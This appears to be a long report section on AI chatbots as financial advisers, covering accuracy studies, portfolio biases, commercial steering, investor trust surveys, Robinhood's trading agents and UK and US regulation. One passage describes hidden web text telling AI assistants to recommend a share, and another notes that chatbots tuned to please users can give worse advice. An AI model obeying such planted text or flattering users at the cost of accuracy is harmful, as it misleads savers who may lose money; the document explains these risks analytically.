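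The largest finance-specific test comes from a company, the UK financial technology firm Saturn, which put 121 questions to 18 models. They failed to answer correctly in 57% of cases (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). That figure combines incorrect and incomplete answers, and it rises to 88% for complex questions (Chen, 2026, *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*). Because an answer that leaves out an exception counts the same as one that invents a rule, the 57% figure overstates how often the models stated something false. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge.

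### Portfolios that lean one way

In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000. The fictional investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take low, medium or high risk. The researchers sent each version to each chatbot ten times, 270 requests in all, and compared the suggested portfolios with a low-cost global share fund.

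The chatbots put over 93% of the money for shares into American companies, compared with 59% in the world fund. If American shares fell by 30% and all others stayed flat, the chatbots' shares would lose about 28% and the fund about 18%. The portfolios also held more in technology and consumer companies than the fund did, and had higher fees. Up to 28% of the money went into three of the most heavily traded investments of the previous three months, compared with 9% in the fund.

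Two of these comparisons are too harsh. An American who will spend the money in dollars has some reason to hold more than 59% in the US. The researchers also report that over half of the money went into active investments, but they count bonds and money market investments as active, so the figure doesn't measure stock picking alone. Asking for each investment's ticker symbol, the short code under which it trades, may also have nudged the models toward single shares.

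From July 2023 to January 2025, the ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios did about as well as the world fund after adjusting for risk, while Copilot's did worse. Winder and colleagues credit the boom in technology shares, so the same concentration in those shares would be costly in a technology slump.

They repeated the test with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found the same leanings, with even more concentration in a few sectors. Newer evidence is more favorable. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mostly recommended diversified funds, and in a study described by King's College London, most models were more cautious than private bankers. So the slant is not always toward risk, and a finding about one model and one way of asking may not hold for others.

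### How reading turns into preference

The likely cause of the American tilt is the training text. Much of it is in English, and the financial press writes far more about Apple than about a Danish pump manufacturer, and much more about single shares than about funds that people buy and hold. When a model continues a sentence such as "you could consider investing in", it is more likely to produce the names that most often followed similar words in training, even if nobody intended this. Winder and colleagues add that models favour recent information, which would push them toward whatever was popular just before training ended.

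Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tried to isolate such leanings. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent reasons to buy and to sell shares in 427 large American companies. Every reason implied a 5% price change. Six other models then chose whether to buy or sell each share ten times, given equal numbers of reasons for both sides in random order. Since the evidence was balanced, a consistent choice had to come from the model itself.

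The preference score is the gap between the number of buy and sell decisions, divided by ten. Nine buys and one sell give 0.8, and a model that chose between buy and sell at random would average about 0.25. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 on the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 on the smallest. Its sector scores ranged from 0.63 for basic materials to 0.84 for technology. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.40 and 0.43 for every company size, and the differences between its sector scores could have been due to chance.

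Lee and colleagues conclude that most models prefer large companies, and attribute this to a "popularity effect" of having read more about them. But nine buys and one sell give the same score, 0.8, as one buy and nine sells. The scores therefore show that the models held firmer views on large companies, but not whether those views were favourable.

In a separate comparison, one side argued that a recent trend would continue and the other that it would reverse. All six models chose the reversal more often, four of them by a statistically significant margin. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the trend chasing in *Biased echoes*, because Winder and colleagues measured how heavily people traded an investment, not whether its price had risen.

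The models also tended to keep their original choices. They nearly always reversed a decision when given only evidence against it, but did so much less often when a minority of the reasons supported it. Even when each opposing reason implied a 15% change and each supporting reason 5%, most models switched less than 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues caution that a reasoning model could add up the percentages, so the method suits older models better than current ones.

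### When someone pays for the answer

Unlike a slant from training data, commercial steering benefits whoever arranges it. A company can advertise beside a chatbot's answers, pay for a place among the products the model chooses from, or pay the chatbot's maker a commission when a user opens an account through an affiliate link. Someone can also plant text on a web page for chatbots to find.

Which? found that Copilot, when asked how to sell a home quickly, showed a sponsored link to a firm that promises to buy houses for cash, often for less than the open market price. In the 2025 test, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to tax-refund companies known for high fees while discussing the tax authority's free tool. Laughlin does not show that those companies paid for the links, and the models may have repeated pages that rank well in searches. On an investing question, Google's AI Overviews linked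 to a YouTube video in which an American enthusiast promoted shares.

So paid links and promotional material reach users, but neither investigation established that a payment changed what a chatbot recommended. Testing that would require comparing answers with and without the payment, which an outsider can seldom do.

A chatbot steering clients towards products that pay commission would be hard to notice, because everything it said could be true. Suppose two funds track the same index, one charging 0.1% a year and the other 0.6%, and the second pays commission. The chatbot could recommend the second while accurately describing the index, the risks and even the fee. A client with £50,000 would then pay £300 a year instead of £50.

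Planted text can slant recommendations without the chatbot maker's involvement. A chatbot that searches the web copies passages from the pages it finds into its prompt, next to the user's question. A page could carry hidden text telling AI assistants to recommend a certain share. A promoter could also publish a hundred ordinary-looking articles praising the share, so that a search returns little else. The link to the share-promoting video shows that the second method is possible, though nothing suggests that the video's creator was aiming at chatbots.

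Steering could also happen inside a model. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) examines whether changing a single neuron, one of the many small units in a model, can set an investment preference to a chosen level. The aim is to correct bias, but a company could use the same method to introduce it.

### What reduces the faults

The obvious way to prevent errors about rules and rates is to have the model look them up in an official source. The UK government's chatbot draws on more than 80,000 pages of official guidance, according to Which?, so a current tax rate should be somewhere in its material. As with company filings, the gain depends on finding the right page, and the University of St. Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance but is often blind* also describes models as better at interpreting information than at searching for it. A model may also not follow a good source once it has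 found one. Which? reported that in the 2025 test, Copilot listed it as a source for a travel question but didn't follow its advice. Official guidance also doesn't answer some questions, such as which bank pays the best rate today.

A program that checks a dated table of legal limits could have caught the mistake in the ISA question, which a calculator would have missed. It would compare the user's £25,000 with the current £20,000 limit and return a warning before the model writes anything. Someone would have to keep the table up to date, and the program would miss any limit left out of it.

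Abstaining has the clearest measured gain. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. (GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% comes from a later version of the test without the questions that had become too easy, so it doesn't show a decline.)

How often a model should abstain depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). AA-Omniscience sets *c* at 1 in its net score, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. For a pension transfer that the client can't undo, *c* might be 9, which raises the threshold to 90%. A model tuned for AA-Omniscience would guess far too often on such questions. But if a model declines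 too readily, the client may turn to a chatbot that guesses.

Laughlin suggests asking two or three tools. Two of the five tools made the mistake on the ISA question, so a saver who picked two at random would have had a 10% chance of two wrong answers, a 30% chance of two right ones and a 60% chance of answers that disagreed. If the answers disagreed, the saver would know to look up the limit.

Consulting a second model helps much less with slanted recommendations than with false facts, because models learn from similar text. All three chatbots in *Biased echoes* leaned heavily toward American shares, so comparing their answers would have falsely reassured an investor. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examines the same problem in trading, where signals from supposedly independent LLMs share a bias.

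Asking for a better portfolio helps a little. When Winder and colleagues added that the investor did not want to pay any management fees, ChatGPT's portfolios held a somewhat smaller share of American investments and were less concentrated. Fees hardly fell, trend chasing did not fall at all, and over 48% of the money still went into investments that the researchers class as active. A firm that offers such advice could instead have a program calculate each portfolio's share in one country, its largest holding and its yearly cost, and reject any portfolio that exceeds a set limit, however the model explains its choices.

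## How investors use and trust AI advice

Faulty chatbot advice, such as an out-of-date tax rate or a lopsided portfolio, costs savers money only if they miss the fault and act on the advice. The harm therefore depends partly on the users, and a more accurate chatbot can do more harm if people trust it more. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people each ask a chatbot an investment question. It gets 10% of the answers seriously wrong, 60% of the people with wrong answers miss the fault, and 20% of those act on it, so 12 people lose money. A more accurate chatbot gets only 5% wrong, but its users trust it more, so 90% of those with wrong answers miss the fault and 40% of those act on it. In that case, 18 people lose money.

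Those percentages are invented. Surveys and experiments give a rough idea of the real ones, although researchers have mostly studied errors, checking and action separately.

### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people use AI for money questions run from 16% to 51%. The best-documented estimate comes from the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an online survey of 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts that the polling firm Yonder ran in April 2026. Yonder set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing and internet ability to make the sample resemble the population. For the United States, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites two surveys, and Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed the people who wrote prompts for their study. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) gives figures for retail investors, members of the public who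 invest their own money.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK adults who do at least one personal finance task | Use AI for at least one such task | 16% | FCA |
| 4,000 US consumers | Have used AI for financial advice or information | 51% | Kapadia and colleagues |
| About 1,000 US adults on the research site Prolific | Used AI for this in the past three months | 48% | Choukhmane and colleagues |
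| US adults who sought financial guidance in the past year | Used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Claude | 18% | Kapadia and colleagues |
| US retail investors | Use AI to choose or change investments | 30% | *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* |

The survey questions differ too much to conclude from the table that Americans use AI for money matters three times as often as the British. "Advice or information" includes looking up what a bond is, and people who take paid surveys on Prolific probably use AI more than most. The 18% comes from a nationally representative survey in which 32% had consulted a professional adviser, 35% had asked family and 73% had searched the internet. Respondents had much more confidence in professional advisers than in AI.

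In the UK, people use AI more for harder financial tasks. About 20% of those who review their investments use it for that, compared with 7% of those dealing with bills. Roughly a third of people who had recently shopped for investments or pensions used AI to help, as did nearly half of the small group who sought debt advice. Among users, 72% had AI summarise or explain something, and 61% asked it to suggest what they should do. About 24% had uploaded personal documents such as bank statements, and 14% had given it continuing access to their data or accounts.

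Yonder also asked what people did after getting AI's help with a financial product. Among those who had used it for investing, 78% compared the answer with other information, 13% spoke to someone at a financial firm, 18% followed the suggestion and 6% ignored it. Respondents could choose more than one answer. These results are fairly reassuring, but the group was small, and people may say they checked because they know they should. It is also easier to spot a false fact than a slanted portfolio by comparing an answer with other information.

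### Who expects to get their money back

One question in the same survey was what a person could do if something went wrong after they asked a general-purpose chatbot for advice about investment options. The correct answer was that none of the formal routes listed was available. The wrong answers were a right to have the firm consider a complaint fairly, and a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK consumers and financial firms.

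| | All consumers | People who use AI | People who use AI for their finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: no formal route | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| Chose at least one route that does not exist | 21% | 24% | 41% |
| Don't know | 39% | 33% | 20% |

In the survey, people who use AI for their finances were no more likely than others to answer the question about protection correctly, but twice as likely to expect protection they do not have. The survey can't show whether using AI causes that belief or whether people who feel protected are more willing to use it.

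*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review led by Sheldon Mills for the FCA, reports that about 26% of consumers trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice. The figure comes from a survey the FCA commissioned as evidence for the review. Yonder asked how far people feel that such tools provide reliable financial information or advice, so the 26% may include people who trust ChatGPT to define an index fund but not to choose one. Another 36% did not consider the tools reliable. Among people who already used AI for financial matters, 57% considered them reliable.

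The users most at risk are those who trust a chatbot to say when it doesn't know something or to avoid misleading them. Yonder calls people with this trust who use AI at least monthly "uncritical" users, and they make up about a fifth of all consumers. Of these, 63% consider AI's financial information reliable, compared with 27% of other regular users, and 39% think they could complain if AI advice went wrong, compared with 18%. They are also more than twice as likely to say they would use an AI tool that acts on its own. The example of the 1,000 people multiplies average rates, which probably understates the harm because the people least likely to notice an error are also the most likely to act on it.

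Younger investors are more trusting of AI. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports the regulator's July 24, 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying some. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 29% for social media influencers. The survey also found that 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information, and 32% expected compensation from the official schemes if AI advice went wrong.

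In the same survey, 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based only on what AI says. This doesn't show that 38% have done so or would. However, 73% knew that AI can be inaccurate, and 86% understood that they should check its sources, so at least 24% must have thought both that they should check and that AI's output alone is enough. Some of them may count opening the chatbot's links as relying only on AI, but others probably know they should check and don't expect to.

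### Telling good advisers from bad

Checking AI advice helps only if people can recognise a fault. Takayanagi and colleagues tested whether they can in the study where participants played investors and discussed four companies with a small model. Each participant tried two versions of the adviser and rated both from 1 to 7.

One comparison, with 29 participants, tested an AI adviser with and without a profile of the client. Participants who used the version with the profile ranked the companies closer to the expert's order, with an average correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.11 for the version without it. Yet participants gave the two versions nearly the same rating for understanding their needs (5.72 with the profile and 5.76 without). Of the seven ratings, only the one for providing the necessary financial knowledge clearly favoured the version with the profile (5.97 against 5.52).

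Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people trusted the worse adviser just as much as the better one. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because most of the other ratings also leaned toward the better adviser, and 29 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. But if participants could tell the two apart, the difference should have appeared in their answers to the question about their own needs.

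In the other comparison, 31 people tried an extroverted adviser and a conscientious one, both with a client profile. They were more willing to use the extroverted one again (5.46 against 4.89), but their company rankings were worse after talking to it (a correlation of 0.12 against 0.26). The evidence for the preference is statistically solid. The evidence for the gap in advice quality is weaker, because each ranking covers only four companies and a single swap changes the correlation a lot. A firm that tuned its chatbot to please users could still end up giving them worse advice.

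Kapadia and colleagues varied the style of financial advice while keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. They showed 285 American adults advice on eight everyday financial decisions in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. Some participants saw a source label that matched the style, some saw a wrong label and some saw none.

The style of the text affected a wider range of people's judgements than the label did, including how safe they considered the advice. Labelling advice as an expert's mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. When participants ranked all three versions for a new decision, they preferred the planner's style even without labels. Editing may explain part of that preference, because a model drafted the AI version and the researchers wrote the other two by hand. The study shows that a professional tone, which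 any chatbot can adopt on request, is enough to make people view advice more favourably. It can't show whether people notice bad advice, because the recommendation never changed.

None of these participants was investing their own money. People with their own savings at stake might check the advice more carefully, or they might be more eager for it to support what they already wanted to do.

### What a disclaimer can do

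One possible remedy is to show a warning beside the answer. In October 2026 an FCA official asked the makers of general-purpose chatbots for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial output, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

There is little direct evidence on whether such warnings work. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 ratings from 52 people of short passages on finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Placement did not significantly change how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Some participants saw the warnings on the AI passages as a sign of honesty, and one said the disclaimer increased their confidence by making the AI seem aware of its limits.

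The study is exploratory, and its main measure can't have captured the effect of the warning alone, because people who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 for the bold version. The finance passages also included the line "This is general information, not financial advice", without presenting the text as a chatbot's. The idea that a warning can increase trust comes only from some participants' written comments, but it is worth testing properly.

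The surveys suggest that a useful disclaimer would tell users that nobody will compensate them for a loss. Only 40% of UK consumers knew that they would have no formal recourse. Nearly three-quarters of the young investors already knew that AI can be wrong, so telling them again is unlikely to change much. A fairly inexpensive experiment with planted errors could test whether this disclaimer would make users check AI advice more carefully.

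### When the alternative is no advice

The comparison so far has been with a careful adviser, but most people don't have one. Mills notes that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice and that about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. For many people, the realistic alternatives to a chatbot are a relative, a search engine or doing nothing.

The case for access to AI advice is strongest for common, simple decisions that a person can undo. A saver who leaves £20,000 in an account paying 1% when another pays 4% gives up £600 a year. Suppose ten such savers follow a chatbot's advice to switch. Nine gain £600 each, and the tenth loses £1,000 because the chatbot misinformed them about a withdrawal penalty. Together they are £4,400 better off in the first year. The tenth saver still has a legitimate grievance, and the calculation would be different for an irreversible pension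 transfer.

The best evidence for this comes from Choukhmane and colleagues, who compared GPT-5.2's advice with what the people who wrote the prompts were already doing and with the ideal in economic theory. The advice fell short of the ideal in the ways already described, but it would have moved most people closer to it. They would have held larger reserves and put less money in single shares and cryptocurrency. The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

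In one vague request from the study, a 25-year-old wrote that they wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings, and that they struggled to justify spending. The researchers replaced the figures with those of a simulated 26-year-old with $24,380 saved and take-home pay of $62,223. The model suggested building an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, investing automatically in diversified funds, and putting $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun. A second model translated this into $17,845 of saving for the year, or 29% of take-home pay. The advice is cautious and fairly standard, but reasonable for someone who has never met an adviser.

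The model often covered topics that people left out of their prompts. Only 6% of prompts mentioned having money available at short notice, but 84% of the answers did. But the model couldn't supply missing facts about a person's finances, and the descriptions people gave averaged 43 words, with only about a third including a dollar amount. In the study's subtitle, *Supply, Demand, and Life Cycle Implications*, "supply" is what the model gives different people who send the same prompt, and "demand" is what people write. People who had used AI for financial guidance before wrote prompts that led to higher recommended saving, and following the resulting advice would leave them with about 5% more wealth at 60 than newcomers.

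All of this assumes that people follow the model's advice every year from age 22, and the study has no data on whether they would. If they follow only the parts they like, the gains shrink and might not be spread evenly.

Access to advice also matters for avoiding fraud. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* compares seven models with 1,201 people on twelve investment offers, some legitimate, some very risky and some fraudulent. The researchers worried that models trained to please might drop their warnings when an investor was already convinced by an offer. Across 3,360 conversations, the models were better than the people at detecting fraud and at resisting pressure from convinced investors, though a warning only helps an investor who heeds it.

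The *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* by the charity Citizens Advice is more cautious. The charity's advisers see more and more people using and trusting chatbots for financial advice, and find that the advice lacks nuance. Their accounts are useful, but people go to Citizens Advice when they have a problem, so its advisers will seldom meet those a chatbot has helped.

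### Letting the agent trade

Until recently, people who took a chatbot's advice had to place the order themselves, which gave them a moment to reconsider. On May 27, 2026, the American broker Robinhood (2026) launched Agentic Trading, which lets customers connect an outside AI agent to a Robinhood account. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that agents can use to operate other companies' services. The customer opens a separate account for the agent, deposits money and gives instructions in ordinary language, such as to keep 20% of the account in one stock and 80% in another.

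The main limit is that the agent can trade only with the money in its separate account. The customer also gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the first version could only buy shares and sell those it held, so a customer who put in $2,000 could lose at most that amount. Robinhood planned to add options, cryptocurrency and futures, and it warns that some options strategies can lose more than the sum invested.

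The limits on what the agent can see are much looser. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can read the account numbers, balances, positions and transaction history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Data the agent passes to its AI provider falls under that provider's terms. Yet none of the tools Robinhood listed for the first version reports the customer's age, income, debts or plans, so the agent has this information only if the customer mentions it.

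An agent can show the customer an order before placing it, and a simulation tool returns warnings about the order. But the customer can tell the agent to trade without asking. Robinhood says that it does not supervise or audit the outside agents and the customer bears all the risk.

In September, Robinhood (2026) announced a simpler version, Robinhood Agents, built into its app. Customers choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and must approve each trade by default, but can easily turn this off. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, while Robinhood's announcement said the service was "coming soon" to eligible US customers. Roberts also wrote that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood's figure is for uses of its tools, including share price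 lookups, so the number of trades must be far lower.

More than 150,000 customers, or about one in 200, had opened accounts for agents by then. That share is much lower than the 20% of UK consumers who told Yonder they would probably or definitely use AI that acts on its own within goals they had set. But the spring version required some technical skill, and the UK question was hypothetical and covered anything from insurance to moving money between accounts. UK consumers were also less willing to use AI with more autonomy. The share fell from 36% for an AI that only recommends to 30% for one that asks permission each time and 20% for one that doesn't ask, with only 4% saying they would definitely use the last.

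When nobody reviews each trade, customers can catch an error only after the trade has gone through. A customer who is notified that the agent has bought the wrong share can sell it, but only at the current price. Text planted on a web page could already slant a chatbot's recommendation, and now it could also cause a purchase.

An agent can also lose money without making an error. One of Robinhood's example instructions is to buy $100 of a share whenever it falls by 2% or more in a day. If the share falls by 3% on 20 days over several months and is flat on the others, the agent buys 20 times, as instructed, and ends up with shares that cost $2,000 and are now worth about $1,520. A person placing those orders by hand might have stopped after the fifth to ask why the price kept falling.

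Approving each trade would restore that pause, but the product gives customers reasons to switch approval off. Robinhood also announced Loops, standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, and suggests using one to look for opportunities overnight, when a sleeping customer can't approve trades. Someone who receives a dozen requests a day may also start approving them without reading them, as people do with familiar warnings. And a standing instruction that suited a customer in September continues in December, even if she has since lost her job and needs the money for rent.

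## How regulators treat AI investment advice

Financial regulators license firms rather than the tools they use. A firm needs permission to advise on investments or execute trades, whether its advice comes from a person, a questionnaire or a language model. Mills explains that the UK rules would apply even to a dentist who started selling investment advice.

The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation from those that don't. A saver who gets bad advice from a firm inside the perimeter can complain to a body that can order compensation, but usually can't if the same advice comes from outside it. Regulators have so far mostly left general-purpose chatbots outside the perimeter.

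### One question, three providers

Suppose a British saver has £50,000, wants to buy a flat in three years, and asks three services which funds to choose. Each tells her to put 80% in share funds and keep the rest in cash. If she follows the advice and shares fall by 40%, she loses £16,000. An adviser who properly considered her plan to buy a flat might have put 20% in shares, and she would have lost £4,000.

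If the answer came from an FCA-authorised investment company's assistant, the company is responsible for it. Recommending particular funds to a person in light of her plans is regulated advice, so the recommendation had to be suitable. She can complain to the company and then, for free, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman would probably not award her the full £16,000, because shares can fall even when the advice is suitable. It would compare her position with where suitable advice would have left her, and here the difference is £12,000. The company can't send her to the maker of the language model behind its assistant, because the FCA holds firms responsible for AI services that others supply, according to EconoTimes. The firm's senior managers also remain responsible, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports.

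If the answer came from a general-purpose chatbot, she cannot take her complaint to the ombudsman or claim on the compensation scheme for failed financial firms. She would have to rely on general law. Consumer protection law may help, but Mills cites a 2025 Law Commission paper that found its effectiveness depends on the context. English courts can also hold someone liable for careless advice if they took on responsibility for it. In the 1963 case that established this, *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, the bank that gave the advice still won because it had said it was answering "without responsibility". A chatbot's maker would likewise point to its disclaimers, though courts can set aside unfair terms in consumer contracts.

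The third provider is an outside agent that chooses the funds and places the orders in her brokerage account. Robinhood's American customers can now arrange this. The broker is responsible for carrying out the orders properly, but it gave no advice. The agent's maker may need authorisation for what the agent does, and if the maker has none, she is in much the same position as the chatbot user. She might also have trouble proving what she told the agent to do. Agents connect to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol, which Mills says lacks strong identity guarantees, clear mandates and strong audit standards.

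| | Authorised firm's assistant | General-purpose chatbot | Outside agent in a brokerage account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes her suitable advice | The firm | Nobody, on the FCA's view | The maker, if it needs authorisation |
| Where she can complain | The firm, then the ombudsman | The maker, then a court | The broker for faulty execution; otherwise unclear |
| Main obstacle to a claim | Showing that the advice was unsuitable | Disclaimers and the lack of a clear duty | Showing who decided on the trade |

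An authorised firm may give a customer a vaguer answer than a chatbot does because it has more regulatory duties. Many authorised firms offer only guidance, which gives information or narrows the options without making a personal recommendation. A newer permission, targeted support, lets firms make suggestions designed for groups of people with similar characteristics, but not for one individual. Firms told the Mills Review that they can't offer personalised help that unregulated AI platforms provide freely.

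### Why chatbots fall outside the UK perimeter

Under UK law, a business needs authorisation if it carries out a specified activity, such as advising on investments, "by way of business", which Mills explains as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury defines what falls under regulation, and the FCA can recommend changes. Telling someone to buy a named fund can be regulated advice, but saying that shares tend to beat cash over twenty years is not, because it concerns no particular investment.

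The FCA says general-purpose chatbots are not regulated but tools set up specifically to give financial advice probably would be, according to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*. Two products could therefore run on the same model and give a saver the same answer but be regulated differently, because one is offered as a financial adviser and the other as a general assistant.

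Gareth Fatchett, of the law firm FS Legal, disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). He accepts that there are legal complications but argues that the FCA's conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. The FCA acknowledges that people use these systems to make investment decisions and warns that the answers may be misleading or out of date.

The definition of regulated investment advice is wider for unauthorised businesses than for most authorised ones. Since 2018, most authorised firms have given regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation. For everyone else, advice on the merits of buying a particular investment can be enough. A chatbot that names a fund and explains why a particular saver should buy it seems to meet both definitions.

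The business test gives the FCA a better argument. A company that sells a tool for writing, programming and research may not be in the business of advising on investments, just as a search engine company isn't when its results include a share tip. This argument weakens if the maker adds features for managing money or earns commission when users open accounts. Mills expects paid placement, referral deals and subscription tiers to make this distinction less clear, and warns that such services could become established before oversight adapts.

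### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. The review took evidence from January and appeared on July 6, 2026. It concludes that the regulatory framework is sound and should be adapted rather than replaced. Responding firms mostly wanted to know how existing rules apply to AI, and none asked to change the rules that make named managers accountable.

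The review describes five levels of increasing AI independence, defined by the role left to the person. The table gives the review's examples for each level and its assessment of how well the regulatory perimeter works there.

| Level | The person's role | Example | State of the perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | AI explains an account's features | Works well |
| 2 | Collaborator | AI compares savings products with the person's input | More complicated |
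| 3 | Consultant | AI builds a plan for switching and asks for preferences | Pressure emerging |
| 4 | Approver | AI prepares a transfer for the person to approve | Under pressure |
| 5 | Observer | AI carries out approved actions and keeps a log | May no longer fit |

Robinhood's built-in agents start at level 4 because customers approve each trade by default, and move to level 5 when a customer turns approval off. A chatbot that answers the £50,000 question is at level 3.

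The review expects two other sets of rules to work through level 3 and to face serious difficulty only at level 5. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named individuals must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their part of a firm, but at level 5 a manager may struggle to show meaningful control over thousands of small decisions. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Both apply only to authorised firms, so they don't protect someone using a general-purpose chatbot.

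Mills is somewhat inconsistent about level 3. According to the recommendations chapter, existing regulation still works at that level, but the assessment table lists the regulatory perimeter as already under emerging pressure. The table fits the evidence better. In the FCA's survey, most people who used AI for their finances had asked it to suggest what they should do, so many savers have already reached level 3.

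In response, the review first recommends that the FCA examine the scale and effects of general-purpose language models outside the perimeter within three to six months, by early January 2027. The work would cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Lawyers would study how the business test applies to general tools, when a conversation turns from guidance into advice, and how the rules on financial promotions apply. The FCA would then choose between amending its guidance, recommending a new perimeter to the government and making no change.

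In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to consider asking the government for more powers. One option is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a particular activity under FCA rules without requiring everyone who does it to be fully authorised. The government could, for example, require chatbots to ask users when they will need their money before recommending funds, without making their makers meet every requirement that applies to wealth managers. The review also suggests giving the FCA the direct powers that the Competition and Markets Authority already has under the UK's digital markets and consumer law.

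The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists six further recommendations for the board to consider:

- coordinate more closely with other authorities
- monitor the move toward autonomous systems
- expand the FCA's AI Lab
- lay the foundations for agents in finance
- use AI in supervision
- develop a trusted public-interest AI service that helps people manage money

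The last would offer savers an alternative to commercial chatbots, which none of the other proposals does.

### What the FCA has done since

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's response in October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). She said the FCA was working six of the seven recommendations into its existing programme. She asked the makers of general-purpose tools for clearer disclaimers, but the FCA set no deadline. The FCA wants consumers to understand the regulatory perimeter better and has not proposed to move it. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports that the regulator intends "to make the existing boundary clear" rather than just widen its remit.

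According to Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, Rusu also criticised authorised firms for building tools that meet no defined need, shut out vulnerable customers or do less than claimed. She said firms should include serious AI failures and near misses in their reports of major incidents. On the same day, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice in areas such as testing results across groups of customers and deciding who is responsible for a system. It imposes no new requirements.

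Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The new powers that Mills suggested are therefore unlikely soon, though the review asked the FCA only to consider them.

The case for waiting is that a law written for today's chatbots could be out of date before it takes effect. Rathi (2026), the FCA's chief executive, made a broader version of this point in June in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, saying that AI is evolving faster than traditional regulation and that the FCA must put more emphasis on competition, collaboration and risks across the whole system. Rules that apply to an activity do last, since the definition of advice needed no change when robo-advisers appeared. But the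 case for waiting does not resolve whether an existing definition already covers chatbots. The FCA could settle its own view on that with guidance, as Mills says.

Early in 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee warned that the authorities' approach to AI was exposing consumers and the financial system to "potentially serious harm". Freshfields (2026) reports that the committee wanted comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to firms' use of AI and what senior managers must do to avoid blame for harm. The October examples only partly meet this request because they list practices without setting new requirements. The request also concerned firms that use AI, so even complete guidance would not change the position of a saver who consults a chatbot on her own.

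The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on November 24, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, some agents may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later, as they gain abilities. The regulator is most concerned about agents that go beyond providing information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Business Quarter (2026), in *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, interprets this as a warning that technology companies could come under financial regulation.

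An agent that buys the unsuitable funds for the saver may need authorisation, but on the FCA's view a chatbot that persuades her to buy them herself does not, even though she can lose the same £16,000 either way. The distinction has some logic, because she has a chance to reconsider before placing her own order, but the evidence that people seldom notice bad advice suggests that this chance protects her less than it seems to.

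### The United States

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. These advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, clients can't waive it. If a chatbot's maker counted as an adviser, a disclaimer saying "this is not financial advice" would not remove the duty.

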